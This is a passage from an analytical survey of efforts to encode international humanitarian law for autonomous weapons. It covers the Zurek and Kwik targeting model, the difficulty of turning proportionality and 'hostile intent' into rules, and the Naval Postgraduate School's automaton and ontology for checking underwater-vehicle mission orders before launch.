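Researchers have more often translated traffic law directly into logic. Salem and colleagues cite several projects that put the German Road Traffic Regulation into higher-order logic or temporal logic, which handles statements about time. Traffic rules have exceptions and vague terms too, but researchers can observe ordinary driving and publish the results, which they can rarely do with military strikes.

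### A model of lawful targeting

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, cover more of the law. They start with NATO's targeting procedure and extract the legal tests that commanders apply at each stage. They then design a hypothetical device that could take over a commander's whole role in targeting, though a commander could also delegate just one of the tests to it.

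The device first lists the available "decisions", each a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and method of delivery. It discards those aimed directly at people or objects it may not attack, then predicts the possible results of the rest. It scores each result for military advantage (MA) and for the well-being of civilians (Civ), which is inversely proportional to incidental harm (IH). Because the results are uncertain, the device multiplies each result's scores by its probability and adds them up to get expected scores for each decision. For example, an attack with an 80% chance of doing no harm and a 20% chance of harm scored at 10 has an expected harm of 2.

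Each decision then faces five tests.

- Article 57(3) of Protocol I: if several targets offer a similar advantage, the device chooses the one that endangers civilians least.
- Proportionality: the harm must not be excessive in relation to the advantage. In a companion paper, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, write this as IH/MA ≤ p, where p is the highest acceptable ratio.
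- Minimisation: the device chooses the decision with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage.
- Treaties: the decision must not involve a forbidden weapon or a forbidden use of one.
- The commander's goals: the decision must reach the minimum scores that the commander has set.

A decision must pass all five tests, and the device ranks the decisions that pass by military advantage. Zurek and colleagues considered systems that weigh arguments for and against an action, but preferred plain formulas because the law prescribes a fixed set of tests before an attack and because formulas are faster to check. They allow machine learning for predictions and scores but want the legal tests to be explicit, so that investigators can later see why the device chose an attack.

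Requiring every test creates its own problem. In an invented example, a commander has three ways to attack the same command post, all good enough for the mission, and p is 0.5.

| Option | MA | IH | IH/MA | Proportionate? | Lowest ratio? | Lawful weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, at night | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bomb, by day | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | No | No | Yes |
| Banned weapon, at night | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes | No |

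The night bombing is the obvious choice, but it fails the minimisation test because the banned weapon has a lower ratio. The banned weapon fails the treaty test, so the device wrongly reports that no lawful attack can achieve the mission. This mistake spares civilians. The designers could correct it by running the treaty and goal tests first and comparing only the options that remain.

Two of the printed formulas also differ from the law they represent. Article 57(3) applies to targets with a "similar" military advantage, which Kwik and colleagues write as ≈, but the 2023 version uses an equals sign. Suppose two targets score 7.00 and 7.01 for military advantage, and attacks on them are expected to kill 3 and 30 civilians respectively. Because the scores are not equal, the formula rules out neither target, although the treaty would require the attacker to choose the first. If ≈ is restored,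 somebody has to decide how close two scores must be to count as similar.

The 2023 paper tests proportionality with the formula MA ≤ p × Civ, where MA is military advantage and Civ falls as civilian harm rises. With p at 10 and Civ at 0.5, an attack passes if its advantage is 4 but fails if its advantage is 6, even though the harm is the same. Reversing the inequality would not fix the formula, because an attack with an advantage of 6 would then pass at a Civ of 0.5 but fail if better planning protected civilians and raised Civ to 0.8. Because Civ moves in the opposite direction to harm, the companion paper's ratio should become a product, with MA × Civ at or above a constant. The error may be only a slip in the algebra, but software that followed the printed formula would apply the wrong rule.

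Zurek and colleagues did no experiment in the 2023 paper. They assume that the device can already tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, although they admit that this is difficult in some cases, such as deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. Kwik and colleagues propose measuring the accuracy of sensors and predictions statistically and checking the legal tests both formally and legally. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (Zurek, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experimental verification of a system that controls compliance. Such an experiment can show that a program applies its formulas, but somebody has to compare the formulas with the treaty to find errors like the equals sign.

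### "Reasonable" and "hostile intent"

*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022), a philosopher's essay from the US Military Academy, argues that people underestimate how hard it is to follow a law because they do it so easily. One example is Article 57(4) of Protocol I, which requires parties fighting at sea or in the air to take all "reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This rule can be strict or almost empty, depending on how demanding the standard of reasonableness is. Schieman cites research in which people judged reasonableness by social norms and context, which suggests that the word may mean different things in different communities.

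"Hostile intent" causes similar trouble in rules of engagement. The US Standing Rules of Engagement define it as the threat of imminent use of force, which still requires judgement to identify. Staffs therefore look for indicators, such as a ship aiming its weapons, closing to within firing range or ignoring warnings. Someone encoding the rule could turn these into thresholds and infer hostile intent when a vessel comes within two nautical miles, keeps heading for the warship and fails to answer three radio calls. This test would wrongly flag a fishing boat with a broken radio heading for a harbour behind the warship, and would miss an attacker who answered the radio.

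Fixing thresholds in advance still has advantages. Lawyers can examine the numbers calmly, and every ship applies the same ones. The harm from an error depends heavily on what the thresholds trigger. If they trigger a call to the officer of the watch or a warning flare, the people on a fishing boat suffer little harm. If they authorise missiles, an error made in turning a vague rule into exact numbers could kill them.

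### Comparing civilian harm with military advantage

Proportionality compares incidental civilian harm with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, counts damage to infrastructure that provides essential services among the harms of fighting in towns. A score for incidental harm therefore has to include a patient who dies because a strike cut the hospital's electricity, as well as people the bomb kills directly.

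Zurek and colleagues describe scoring harm and advantage as the key technical and moral challenge of their model. Any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, and a simple formula can express that. It is less clear whether the death of a health worker is worse than that of a farmer, or whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. The researchers suggest either writing a scoring formula or training a model on results that human annotators have scored. Training would hide some disagreements between annotators. If half of them score a strike's harm at 2 and half at 8, a standard regression model will learn to predict about 5, a score that none of them gave. The limit p also depends on the scale. If annotators score harm out of 100 instead of 10 and leave the scale for advantage unchanged, p has to rise tenfold to keep the same rule.

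The legal test for proportionality is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time, not a number, and reasonable commanders can disagree. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022) presents a weighting model that compares harm with advantage, and identifies this standard as one of the problems with using the model. Arkin's ethical governor also calculates expected damage, but Nallur concluded in 2020 that no known governor could make the inferences needed to judge proportionality.

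A deliberately strict limit partly solves this problem. Suppose that scores are reliable and that reasonable commanders would set the highest acceptable ratio anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A machine with p set at 0.3 would refuse some attacks that the law allows, but it would never make one that all these commanders considered excessive. This approach works for attacks because a machine can usually refuse to attack without breaking the law. It works less well when refusing would leave other people undefended, and it doesn't correct unreliable scores.

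Some critics object to the calculation itself, even when a person makes the final decision. HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, accepts that targeting software can help to protect civilians but warns that it may reduce proportionality to "mere numerical computations" and sideline legal and ethical judgement. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* traces this quantification back to the Vietnam War and argues that commanders must exhaust their duties of care and precaution before and during the proportionality assessment. On that view, staff who see a ratio of 0.49 against a limit of 0.5 should still look for a less harmful attack, but a screen that showed only "proportionate" might encourage them to stop looking.

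### Rules that depend on other rules

Even a clear rule may be impossible to apply on its own. Schieman calls this the global reasoning problem. His example from treaty law is Article 23(b) of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which forbids killing enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 field manual interpreted this as a ban on assassination and on offering rewards for an enemy "dead or alive". A programmer who had only the article would probably not know to prohibit such rewards.

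He also describes two rules that conflicted in counter-insurgency operations. The First Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles and establishes the red cross and red crescent as their emblems. Rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to attack unmarked civilian vehicles, including some that appeared to be giving life-saving care, because insurgents often used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a fight. Schieman argues that soldiers cannot reconcile the two rules from their wording alone, because they need to know the purpose of each and what has been happening nearby.

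An encoder might settle this conflict without realising it, through the definition of MedicalVehicle. If the definition requires a visible emblem, every unmarked ambulance falls outside the prohibition and the rules appear to agree. If it requires only that the vehicle carry the wounded for treatment, the rules contradict each other whenever someone loads a casualty into an unmarked van. Defeasible logic can then give the protection of the wounded priority over the permission to attack, but only if the encoder has chosen this second definition.

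One reply to Schieman is that a machine need not understand the law so long as its behaviour complies with it. Arkin compares machines with human soldiers, some of whom commit atrocities, so a machine could improve on them without being perfect. Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, make the same comparison and call scholars who insist that autonomous weapons can never comply "techno-pessimists". Schieman has some sympathy with the reply, but he worries that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct might learn to avoid targeting civilians other things being equal, when the rule is never to target them intentionally. The two rules would produce the same behaviour in most training examples and differ in the rare case where killing a civilian offered a large advantage. Writing soon after ChatGPT appeared, he accepts that advances in that technology may answer his doubts. Even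 then, a test could distinguish the two rules only if it included one of those rare cases.

### Coalition partners with different rules

Santos and colleagues note that rules of engagement vary across nations and usually appear in manuals that require interpretation. The underlying law varies too. The United States has never ratified Protocol I, so it is not bound by Article 13 as a treaty rule, although many of its allies are. One partner may also have accepted a weapons ban that another has not.

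The cautious solution is to allow a joint action only if the rules of every participating nation allow it. If ship A's rules permit warning shots and boarding, and ship B's permit boarding and disabling fire, the only joint action open to them is boarding. With more partners, there may be no action that all of their rules permit. If the ontology records which nation issued each rule, a planning program can then look for a partner whose own rules permit the task. This does not settle whether the other partners may help, for example by refuelling an aircraft that carries out a strike.

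Shared terms can also mislead when nations define them differently. Suppose nation A treats a radar lock as proof of hostile intent and nation B does not. If a ship from A sends the message "hostile intent: yes", the software on B's ship may open fire based on a definition B's government never accepted. The ships can avoid this by exchanging the observation, such as "fire-control radar locked on at 14:02", and each applying its own nation's rule. This requires more data and a common vocabulary for observations, but nations can agree on what a radar did much more easily than on whether it showed hostile intent.

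### Errors in the facts, and narrower missions

To apply Article 13, the machine must determine whether someone has used the clinic for harmful acts, whether the deadline has passed and whether the warning went unheeded. If it gets each of these right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right about 86% of the time (0.95³). Errors are often not independent; for example, smoke over the clinic may spoil several observations at once. Depending on how the errors overlap, the machine could get all three right anywhere from 85% to 95% of the time.

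The risk of wrongly removing protection depends on the clinic's actual situation. If nobody has misused it, no deadline has passed and no warning has gone unheeded, the machine must make three errors at once. At the same independent error rate, this happens in about one in 8,000 cases. For the clinic whose mortar crew fired, received a warning and left before the deadline, two of the three conditions are true, so a single error is enough. The chance is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about one in 22. A test on ordinary hospitals would make the machine look very safe because it would leave out the situation in which an unlawful attack is most likely.

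A force can reduce this risk by narrowing the mission. Kwik and colleagues point out that a weapon which operates only where there are no civilians can skip the proportionality and minimisation tests. Even a weapon that is poor at distinguishing civilian from military objects may be acceptable, they note, if it is designed to work underwater. They contrast this with the Gulf War, when Iraq drew wide condemnation for firing inaccurate Scud missiles at Israeli population centres. The same kind of missile might pass a legal review if it were designed only for places without civilians. Narrowing the mission therefore makes the commander responsible for establishing that no civilians are in the area and for noticing if any enter.

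Another reply is to refer doubtful cases to a human. Because each test in the model by Zurek and colleagues is a separate module, a commander could let the device compare delivery methods but make the proportionality decision personally. The commander remains legally responsible for whatever is delegated. Referral requires a working radio link and enough time for the person to look at more than the machine's recommendation. The machine also has to detect that a case is doubtful. If a classifier mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier with 99% confidence, a rule that refers only low-confidence cases will not refer it.

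## Checking mission orders by automated reasoning before launch

Much of the difficulty in turning Article 13 into logic came from asking a machine to apply the law itself. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School leave that task to commanders and their staffs, who work out what the law and the rules of engagement require of a particular mission and write those requirements into the orders as constraints, such as a minimum distance from other ships. Software then checks before launch that the orders are consistent and suit the vehicle. The project's website, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, lists this division of labour among its key insights: ethical constraints inform the mission plan, but ethical behaviours do not define it.

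*Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that combines an order language, an execution model and an ontology. Staffs write the orders in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL). The Mission Execution Automaton steps through them from one goal to the next. The Mission Execution Ontology (MEO) defines what a valid mission is, so that a reasoner can test the orders against that definition.

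### A mission with five goals and six constraints

The group's standard example is an underwater vehicle that searches two areas, takes an environmental sample and meets another vehicle.

| Goal | Task | On success | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2 | Take a sample from Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3 | Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4 | Meet vehicle 2 in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
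| 5 | Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Abort |

AVCL expresses this in XML, a text format that marks each item with nested tags. Brutzman and Blais (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, give a simplified version, in which Goal 1 looks like this:

```
<Goal area="A" id="goal1">
  <Search nextOnSuccess="goal2" nextOnFailure="goal3"/>
</Goal>
```

Real orders need more detail. One fuller version of Goal 1 sets a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres, a band of depths, and a required detection probability of 0.8, but leaves the route to the vehicle. An XML checker compares the orders with AVCL's schema, which lists the permitted tags and kinds of value. The checker rejects errors such as a misspelt tag or a word where a number belongs.

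Automated reasoning does not catch a wrong number that is still a valid value. In an early write-up of this search, the researchers' English description gave the depth as 25 to 50 metres, while the AVCL beside it gave 25 to 75. Both are valid depth ranges, so only someone who knows what the commander wanted can say which is right.

Six constraints limit how the vehicle may pursue its goals:

1. It must keep its navigational accuracy within acceptable limits (whole mission).
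2. All safety equipment must work (whole mission).
3. All mission systems must work (Goals 1 to 3).
4. It must stay 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep (Goals 1 to 4).
5. It must be able to detect surface contacts, meaning ships and boats, within 5,000 metres (whole mission).
6. It must keep at least 1,000 metres from any surface contact it detects (Goal 1 at least).

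None of these constraints refers to ethics or law, but the researchers call them ethical because a vehicle that breaks them may sink a fishing boat. Another reason is that the same mechanism could be used for a no-fly zone or a requirement for human permission before firing.

### Why a threatened breach has its own branch

The researchers give every goal a third outcome, besides success and failure, for a threatened breach. If a planner treated a threatened breach as a failure, the vehicle would still stop in time, which matters most, but it would then do whatever the planner had chosen for failure. In the example, if the vehicle searches Area A and finds nothing, it makes sense to go on to Area B. If it abandons Area A because its navigation has drifted beyond the limit, Area B is a poor choice, since the vehicle's navigation will probably be no better there. A threatened breach during Goal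 1 therefore sends the vehicle to the rendezvous.

The third branch adds no logical power, because a planner could get the same behaviour from more two-way branches, but it is useful in practice. With it, the planner has to decide for each goal what the vehicle should do when it could continue but must not, and the mission log records whether the vehicle stopped because it was unable to continue or because it was not allowed to. Programming languages handle exceptions separately from normal results for similar reasons, and the current ontology file calls the third outcome "EXCEPTION".

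The group has defined this outcome in different ways. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017), it can mean that conditions make it unethical to finish the goal, that time has run out, or that the vehicle cannot tell whether it has succeeded. Elsewhere the group treats a time-out as an ordinary failure. The difference matters in Area A because a vehicle that has only run out of time could usefully search Area B, but under the 2017 definition it would go to the rendezvous. In 2022 Brutzman and colleagues also narrowed the meaning of failure, so that only a final, irrecoverable failure triggers the failure branch. After most setbacks, such as an engine that does not start, the vehicle keeps working on the same goal.

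The vehicle has to predict a breach so that it can act before one happens. Suppose a ship is 1,400 metres away and closing at 10 metres a second, about 20 knots. It will cross the 1,000-metre limit in 40 seconds. A vehicle that needs a minute to get clear must react before the ship gets this close, but the orders specify only the 1,000-metre limit, and other software has to determine when a breach is imminent.

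### The Mission Execution Automaton

The school's control architecture divides the work as a submarine's crew does. The strategic level, like the captain, chooses the next goal. The tactical level, like the watch officers, carries it out, and the execution level, like the junior crew, works the rudders and sensors. The Mission Execution Automaton belongs to the strategic level. It is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. The researchers define it as

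M = (Q, Γi, Γr, b, δ, γ, q0, F)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The finite set of states | Goals 1 to 5, "complete" and "abort" |
| Γi | The commands it can send to the tactical level | "Search Area A" and so on |
| Γr | The replies it can receive | Success, failure, constraint |
| b | The blank command, which calls for no action, so that the machine halts | The command in "complete" and "abort" |
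| δ | The function from a state and a reply to the next state | δ(Goal 1, success) = Goal 2 |
| γ | The function from a state to its command | γ(Goal 3) = "Search Area B" |
| q0 | The initial state | Goal 1 |
| F | The set of final states | "Complete" and "abort" |

They add a set C of constraints and a function τ that gives the constraints that apply in each state. For instance, τ(Goal 1) contains all six constraints.

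In state q, the machine sends the command γ(q), waits for a reply r, and then moves to state δ(q, r). It repeats this until it reaches a final state. The design generalises the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by replacing its tape with an outside agent. In Prolog, the program that runs any mission is 14 lines long, and the orders for this mission are 28 lines long.

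The outside agent can be a robot, a simulation or a person, because the automaton receives only its reply. An officer can therefore rehearse the mission at a desk. The program outputs "Search Area A", the officer types success, failure or constraint, and the program outputs the next goal.

In one of the group's printed rehearsals, the tester answers "constraint" every time, so the vehicle gives up the search, then the rendezvous, then the return, and aborts. A fault in the safety equipment could cause this, because Constraint 2 covers the whole mission, including the journey home. A planner who would rather have the vehicle return despite such a fault can discover the problem before launch and limit Constraint 2 to the first four goals.

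### Rehearsing every sequence

The mission is small enough for an officer to rehearse every possible sequence of outcomes. The sequences are easiest to count backward from the end. In the two-branch version, Goal 5 has two outcomes. Goal 4 also has two, and either can be followed by both outcomes of Goal 5, which makes four sequences. Continuing back to Goal 1 gives 18 sequences.

In the printed test runs of the three-branch version, a threatened breach during Goal 1 leads to Goal 4, one during Goal 4 leads to Goal 5, and one during Goal 5 leads to an abort. If a threatened breach during Goal 2 or Goal 3 also leads to Goal 4, there are 75 sequences.

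| Starting from | Two branches | Three branches |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Goal 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| Goal 3 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |
| Goal 2 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 27 + 3 + 9 = 39 |
| Goal 1 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 39 + 27 + 9 = 75 |

Changing which later goals the vehicle is sent to from Goals 2 and 3 gives a total between 57 and 93. An officer could still review that many in an afternoon.

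This works only because the mission has no loops. If a failed search of Area B sent the vehicle back to search it again, it could fail any number of times, and the list of possible sequences would never end. The researchers originally banned loops at the strategic level. They also banned goals that the vehicle can never reach and non-final goals that it can never leave. Under these rules every mission ends, and a tester can finish the list.

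By 2022 Brutzman and colleagues had relaxed the ban to allow loops with time-outs. With a time-out, the list is still finite, but longer. If the time limit allows at most three searches of Area B, the two-branch version grows from 18 sequences to 34.

Larger missions have too many possible sequences for a person to test, even without loops. Twenty goals with three outcomes each can produce up to 3²⁰ sequences, about 3.5 billion. The Naval Postgraduate School records that in December 2020 Jon Cefalu, a software developer, showed the project a Python program that exhaustively tests variations of a mission and detects loops. A reviewer can also read each branch separately, because the automaton has no memory and the next goal depends only on the present goal and its outcome. A mission of 20 goals has just 60 branches. But reading them one at a time may not reveal that some long route skips a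 step the commander considers essential. Model checking, which examines the states a program can reach, is better for finding such omissions than a list of sequences.

Exhaustive rehearsal covers only the strategic level. Searching Area A may involve loops: a vehicle without a reliable map can move from one patch of seabed to the next, back up when it meets an obstacle, and remember where it has been. Nobody can test that procedure on every possible seabed. The researchers answer that a bad search is another reason for Goal 1 to fail, and that the orders already specify what happens then. If the search runs too long, a time-out stops it. This covers a search that gets stuck or reports failure, but not one in which the vehicle passes 600 metres from a yacht, fails to detect it, and reports success.

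### The case against rule inference in command

The group uses a reasoner to check orders before launch, but argues against letting one choose a vehicle's next goal at sea. Its first robot submarine, Phoenix, used a reasoner in roughly that second role. Prolog received the mission's rules, facts and goals and tried to satisfy them all, and the vehicle carried out the mission as a side effect of the proof. If no proof existed, the mission aborted. Phoenix completed its missions, but the researchers could not list beforehand everything the program might do.

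Brutzman and Blais's main objection is that if two rules conflict and nobody has noticed, the program's behaviour becomes unpredictable, possibly at the worst moment. A commander who could not have foreseen what the vehicle would do cannot reasonably accept responsibility for it. They therefore want the strategic level to use only finite-state machines and propositional logic, in which each statement is either true or false. They accept machine learning at lower levels for classifying noisy sensor data, but consider it unsuitable for following rules of engagement or the law.

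The researchers overstate their case when they also appeal to Gödel's 1931 proof about arithmetic and to the undecidability of predicate logic. Gödel showed that no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list proves every truth of arithmetic, but a mission with five goals and six constraints does not need a theory of arithmetic. Rules about a fixed list of named things reduce to propositional logic, which is decidable. The small answer set program for Article 13 used only such rules, so undecidability is no objection to it.

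The argument from responsibility is better. A commander can read 15 branches and know what the vehicle will do after each outcome, whereas even an expert may not be able to predict what 60 interacting rules will produce. The drawback is that the vehicle can respond only to situations its planner foresaw. If it comes across a drowning sailor on the way to the rendezvous, it may have no branch that covers rescuing him. A rule-based system with a general duty to save life might do better, or it might mistake a floating log for a person and abandon its mission.

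### The Mission Execution Ontology

Rehearsal tests where a mission's branches lead, and the ontology brings the vehicle into the check as well. It has classes for missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and for a vehicle's features, a goal's intended outcomes and the ways a goal can end. A conversion program breaks the AVCL orders into short statements, such as "Goal 1 has next goal on success Goal 2", and the reasoner tests these against the ontology's rules.

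The table gives five of the rules. M6 and M7 are written in ordinary first-order logic, which makes them easier to read. The last column compares the rules with version 3.1 of the ontology file, which the Naval Postgraduate School publishes.

| Rule | Formula | Plain reading | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Mission ⊑ ∃startsWith.Goal ⊓ =1 startsWith | Every mission starts with exactly one goal | Present |
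| M6 | performableBy(m, v) → ∀c (hasConstraint(m, c) → canIdentify(v, c)) | A vehicle can perform a mission only if it can recognise a threatened breach of every constraint | Absent |
| M7 | performableBy(m, v) → ∀g (includes(m, g) → hasCapability(v, g)) | A vehicle can perform a mission only if it is capable of every goal | Absent |
| C3 | appliesTo ∘ includes ⊑ appliesTo | A constraint on a mission applies to every goal in the mission | Present, under another name |
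| G7 | ¬follows(g, g) | No goal comes after itself | Partly present |

The sign ∘ joins two relations end to end. Under C3, if Constraint 2 applies to the mission and the mission includes Goal 5, then Constraint 2 applies to Goal 5. The planner therefore doesn't have to attach the constraint to each goal by hand. The same rule is also why the vehicle could not go home in the rehearsal.

The file includes only part of G7 because OWL reasoners cannot handle a relation that is both transitive and forbidden to link a thing to itself. "Follows" is transitive, so if Goal 4 follows Goal 3 and Goal 5 follows Goal 4, then Goal 5 follows Goal 3. The file therefore forbids a goal only from coming immediately after itself. If Goal 3 leads to Goal 4 and Goal 4 leads back to Goal 3, the reasoner correctly infers that Goal 3 follows itself but does not report an error.

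One of the project's queries can find this loop by searching for every goal that follows itself. It is written in SPARQL, the standard language for querying data of this kind. The reasoner must run first to infer statements such as "Goal 3 follows Goal 3", which the orders don't state directly.

M6 and M7 matter most for safety because they connect the orders to the vehicle. In 2022 Brutzman and colleagues stated that the ontology can validate that proposed vehicles can complete a mission's goals. Version 3.1 has the relations for this, but the rule that a vehicle can perform a mission if it can meet all the goals is written in a comment, which reasoners do not process. A placeholder for "can perform all goals" is marked "TODO".

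### Inferring a sensor that does not exist

Suppose a small vehicle called Scout has a depth gauge and a compass, but nothing that can detect ships. A planner records that Scout can perform the search-and-sample mission. Constraint 5 requires the vehicle to detect surface contacts within 5,000 metres, so the check should fail.

With version 3.1, the reasoner reports nothing, because the file has no rule connecting the two facts. A modeller might repair this by adding M6 as an OWL axiom:

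canPerform ∘ hasConstraint ⊑ canIdentify

This correctly states M6, which says that if a vehicle can perform a mission and the mission has a constraint, the vehicle can identify a breach of that constraint. But it makes the result worse, because under the open-world assumption the reasoner takes the planner's claim as true and infers that Scout can detect ships. The reasoner would report an inconsistency only if someone had also recorded that Scout cannot identify a breach of Constraint 5, and a planner who knew that would probably not have chosen Scout.

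The reverse of M6 is also difficult to model. Under this rule, a vehicle that can identify every constraint is suitable, at least as far as constraints go, but the researchers found it difficult to express "every" in OWL 2. Even if Scout could identify all six listed constraints, the reasoner could not conclude that it could identify every constraint on the mission, because there might be a seventh that nobody has written down. Someone would first have to state that the list is complete.

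A SPARQL query avoids both difficulties because it looks for what is absent from the data:

```
SELECT ?vehicle ?constraint WHERE {
  ?mission meo:isPerformableBy ?vehicle .
  ?mission meo:hasConstraint ?constraint .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?vehicle meo:canIdentify ?constraint }
}
```

The words with question marks are blanks to fill, and "meo:" marks a term from the ontology. The query finds each vehicle that is supposed to perform a mission and pairs it with each constraint for which the data contain no matching ability. It returns Scout and Constraint 5.

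The query works only if M6 stays out of the ontology. Otherwise, the reasoner infers from M6 that Scout can detect ships, and the query finds that ability and returns nothing. The reasoner can still run beforehand to collect the constraints that the planner attached to individual goals. The query also returns nothing if the planner has not named a vehicle, so an empty result does not guarantee that a capable vehicle has been assigned.

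SHACL can express the same test as a standing condition that the data must link each vehicle named in the mission to Constraint 5. If a link is missing, the SHACL program reports a violation, and the planner has to supply the missing ability or choose another vehicle.

Recording real sensors in version 3.1 causes a different problem, because it makes the ontology inconsistent. The file defines a vehicle as able to identify whatever its features can measure. It also defines anything a feature measures as an end condition and anything a vehicle identifies as a constraint, and nothing can be both. If a planner records that a vehicle's sonar can measure something, the reasoner must put that thing in both classes, so it declares the whole ontology inconsistent. The mismatched entries appear on neighbouring lines in the answer to one of the project's own queries, published by the Naval Postgraduate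 School, which lists the classes that each relation connects. The mismatch looks like a slip, because features test constraints according to a comment in the file, and changing one entry would remove the clash. Until that entry is changed, planners can assert that a vehicle can identify Constraint 5 without recording any equipment that would let it do so.

### Missing branches and duplicate names

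The open-world assumption also weakens the check for complete orders. Version 3.1 requires each goal to have a next goal for at least one of its three outcomes. For ethical reasons, the researchers introduced a branch for threatened breaches. If the planner omits that branch from Goal 3, the reasoner reports no error, because Goal 3 still has a next goal after success.

The same axiom causes odd results at the end of the mission. Goal 5 leads only to "complete" or "abort", so the reasoner infers a sixth goal that nobody wrote, which then needs its own next goal. A SPARQL query that looks for empty branches and exempts final goals would find the planner's omission without adding goals.

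In M1, the reasoner can miss a mistake in a mission because two names may refer to the same goal. Suppose an editing error makes the mission start with both Goal 1 and Goal 5, although the rule allows only one starting goal. As with the two commanders' names in the earlier example, the reasoner infers that Goal 1 and Goal 5 are the same goal, so searching Area A and going home become a single task. If the second starting goal had been Goal 3, the reasoner would have found a contradiction, but only because Goal 3 happens to come immediately after Goal 1 when the search fails, and no goal may come immediately after itself.

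Listing the permitted values does not catch a misspelling either. If an ontology says that the only end conditions are success, failure and exception, and someone types "sucess", the reasoner infers that "sucess" is another name for one of the three. A SHACL test that allows exactly one starting goal does not merge names in this way, because it counts the entries in the data.

### Errors the checks have found

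The best evidence that these checks are useful comes from Blais and Brutzman (2020), in *Reasoning and querying examples using Protégé tool with transformed AVCL missions*. They loaded an anti-piracy mission, one of the project's four naval scenarios, into Protégé, a program for editing ontologies. The ontology contributed 133 axioms and the mission 270. A reasoner called HermiT found an inconsistency and traced it to two goals, each of which listed itself as its next goal. The researchers had written the mission themselves, and their validation outside Protégé had missed both errors. They corrected the orders and noted that they still had to find out why the other check had failed.

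They then queried a second mission, for rescuing a sailor who had fallen overboard, to find which of its goals had an end condition. None did, so the mission did not fit some of the ontology's original design ideas. This was partly a problem with the query, because a goal's actual end condition is unknown until the vehicle has attempted the goal. A comment in version 3.1 now says that a plan can record only possible end conditions.

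This evidence is encouraging but limited. Finding two errors shows that the reasoner can catch mistakes that experts overlook, but not how many mistakes remain. The researchers could have measured this by planting 50 known errors in a set of missions, such as missing branches and unsuitable vehicles, and counting how many each check found, but they did not do so in this demonstration. With the axioms in version 3.1, the reasoner would detect neither a missing branch nor an unsuitable vehicle.

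The project also converts the AVCL orders into one format for the reasoner and into Lisp, Prolog and other languages for testing and for use on different robots. One of the researchers' requirements is that nothing may alter the meaning of a mission between the operator's approval and its execution. If a conversion program drops a branch from the Lisp version but not from the reasoner's version, the reasoner approves orders that differ from those the robot follows.

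Work on these problems seems to have slowed or moved out of public view. In July 2026, the newest dated entry on the project's website was for a symposium in March 2022. In 2025, the front page of the project's repository, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, described the project's aims but gave no newer results. Lentz, a contributor, made the latest visible change to the ontology in about 2022, editing a variant of version 3.1. The Naval Postgraduate School had added classes for legal accountability to this variant, including what commanders must consider before an operation.

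### Constraints as names

The reasoner treats Constraint 6 as a name with links to a mission, to goals and perhaps to vehicles. The sentence about keeping 1,000 metres from other ships is only a description, so changing it to "approach every ship to within 1,000 metres" would not change the result of the check. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out what a constraint means, when a breach is imminent and what makes a goal succeed or fail. Developers and commanders would need separate text and diagrams for these details.

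The check can therefore miss real contradictions. Orders that require both hourly radio reports and radio silence, as in the earlier example, would pass because the two constraints have different names and the vehicle may be able to monitor both. An ontology would have to represent transmitting, silence and time to detect the conflict. The group also assumes that the plan has already settled any competing ethical priorities, so the check doesn't help if saving a swimmer would mean entering a forbidden area.

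The reasoner also does not detect missing constraints. Deleting Constraint 6 makes the mission easier to approve, because the vehicle then needs one fewer ability. Future queries mentioned on the project's website would check whether the necessary constraints are present. A navy could already write some of these checks in SHACL, for example by requiring every mission that crosses a shipping lane to include a minimum distance from ships. But people who know the law and the sea would again have to decide which constraints each kind of mission needs.

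The abilities are also declared, and Constraint 5 shows that a declaration may be weak evidence of an ability. A vehicle can test its sonar and estimate the sonar's range from the state of the water, but if it fails to detect a ship 4,000 metres away, it usually has no sign that it missed anything. The ontology either records that a vehicle "can identify Constraint 5" or does not, and it includes no detection rate or weather conditions. Brutzman and Blais limit their present claims to maritime operations where telling friend, foe and neutral apart is manageable.

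Only tests can show what an unmanned system can actually do. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a technical report for the arms manufacturer Raytheon, which funded the work, places validation between writing the orders and trying them in simulation. It also recommends that the navy set up a process to qualify unmanned systems for particular missions, much as it qualifies sailors. Scout would then have to detect ships in trials before a planner could record that it can, and the record could include the conditions in which it did so.

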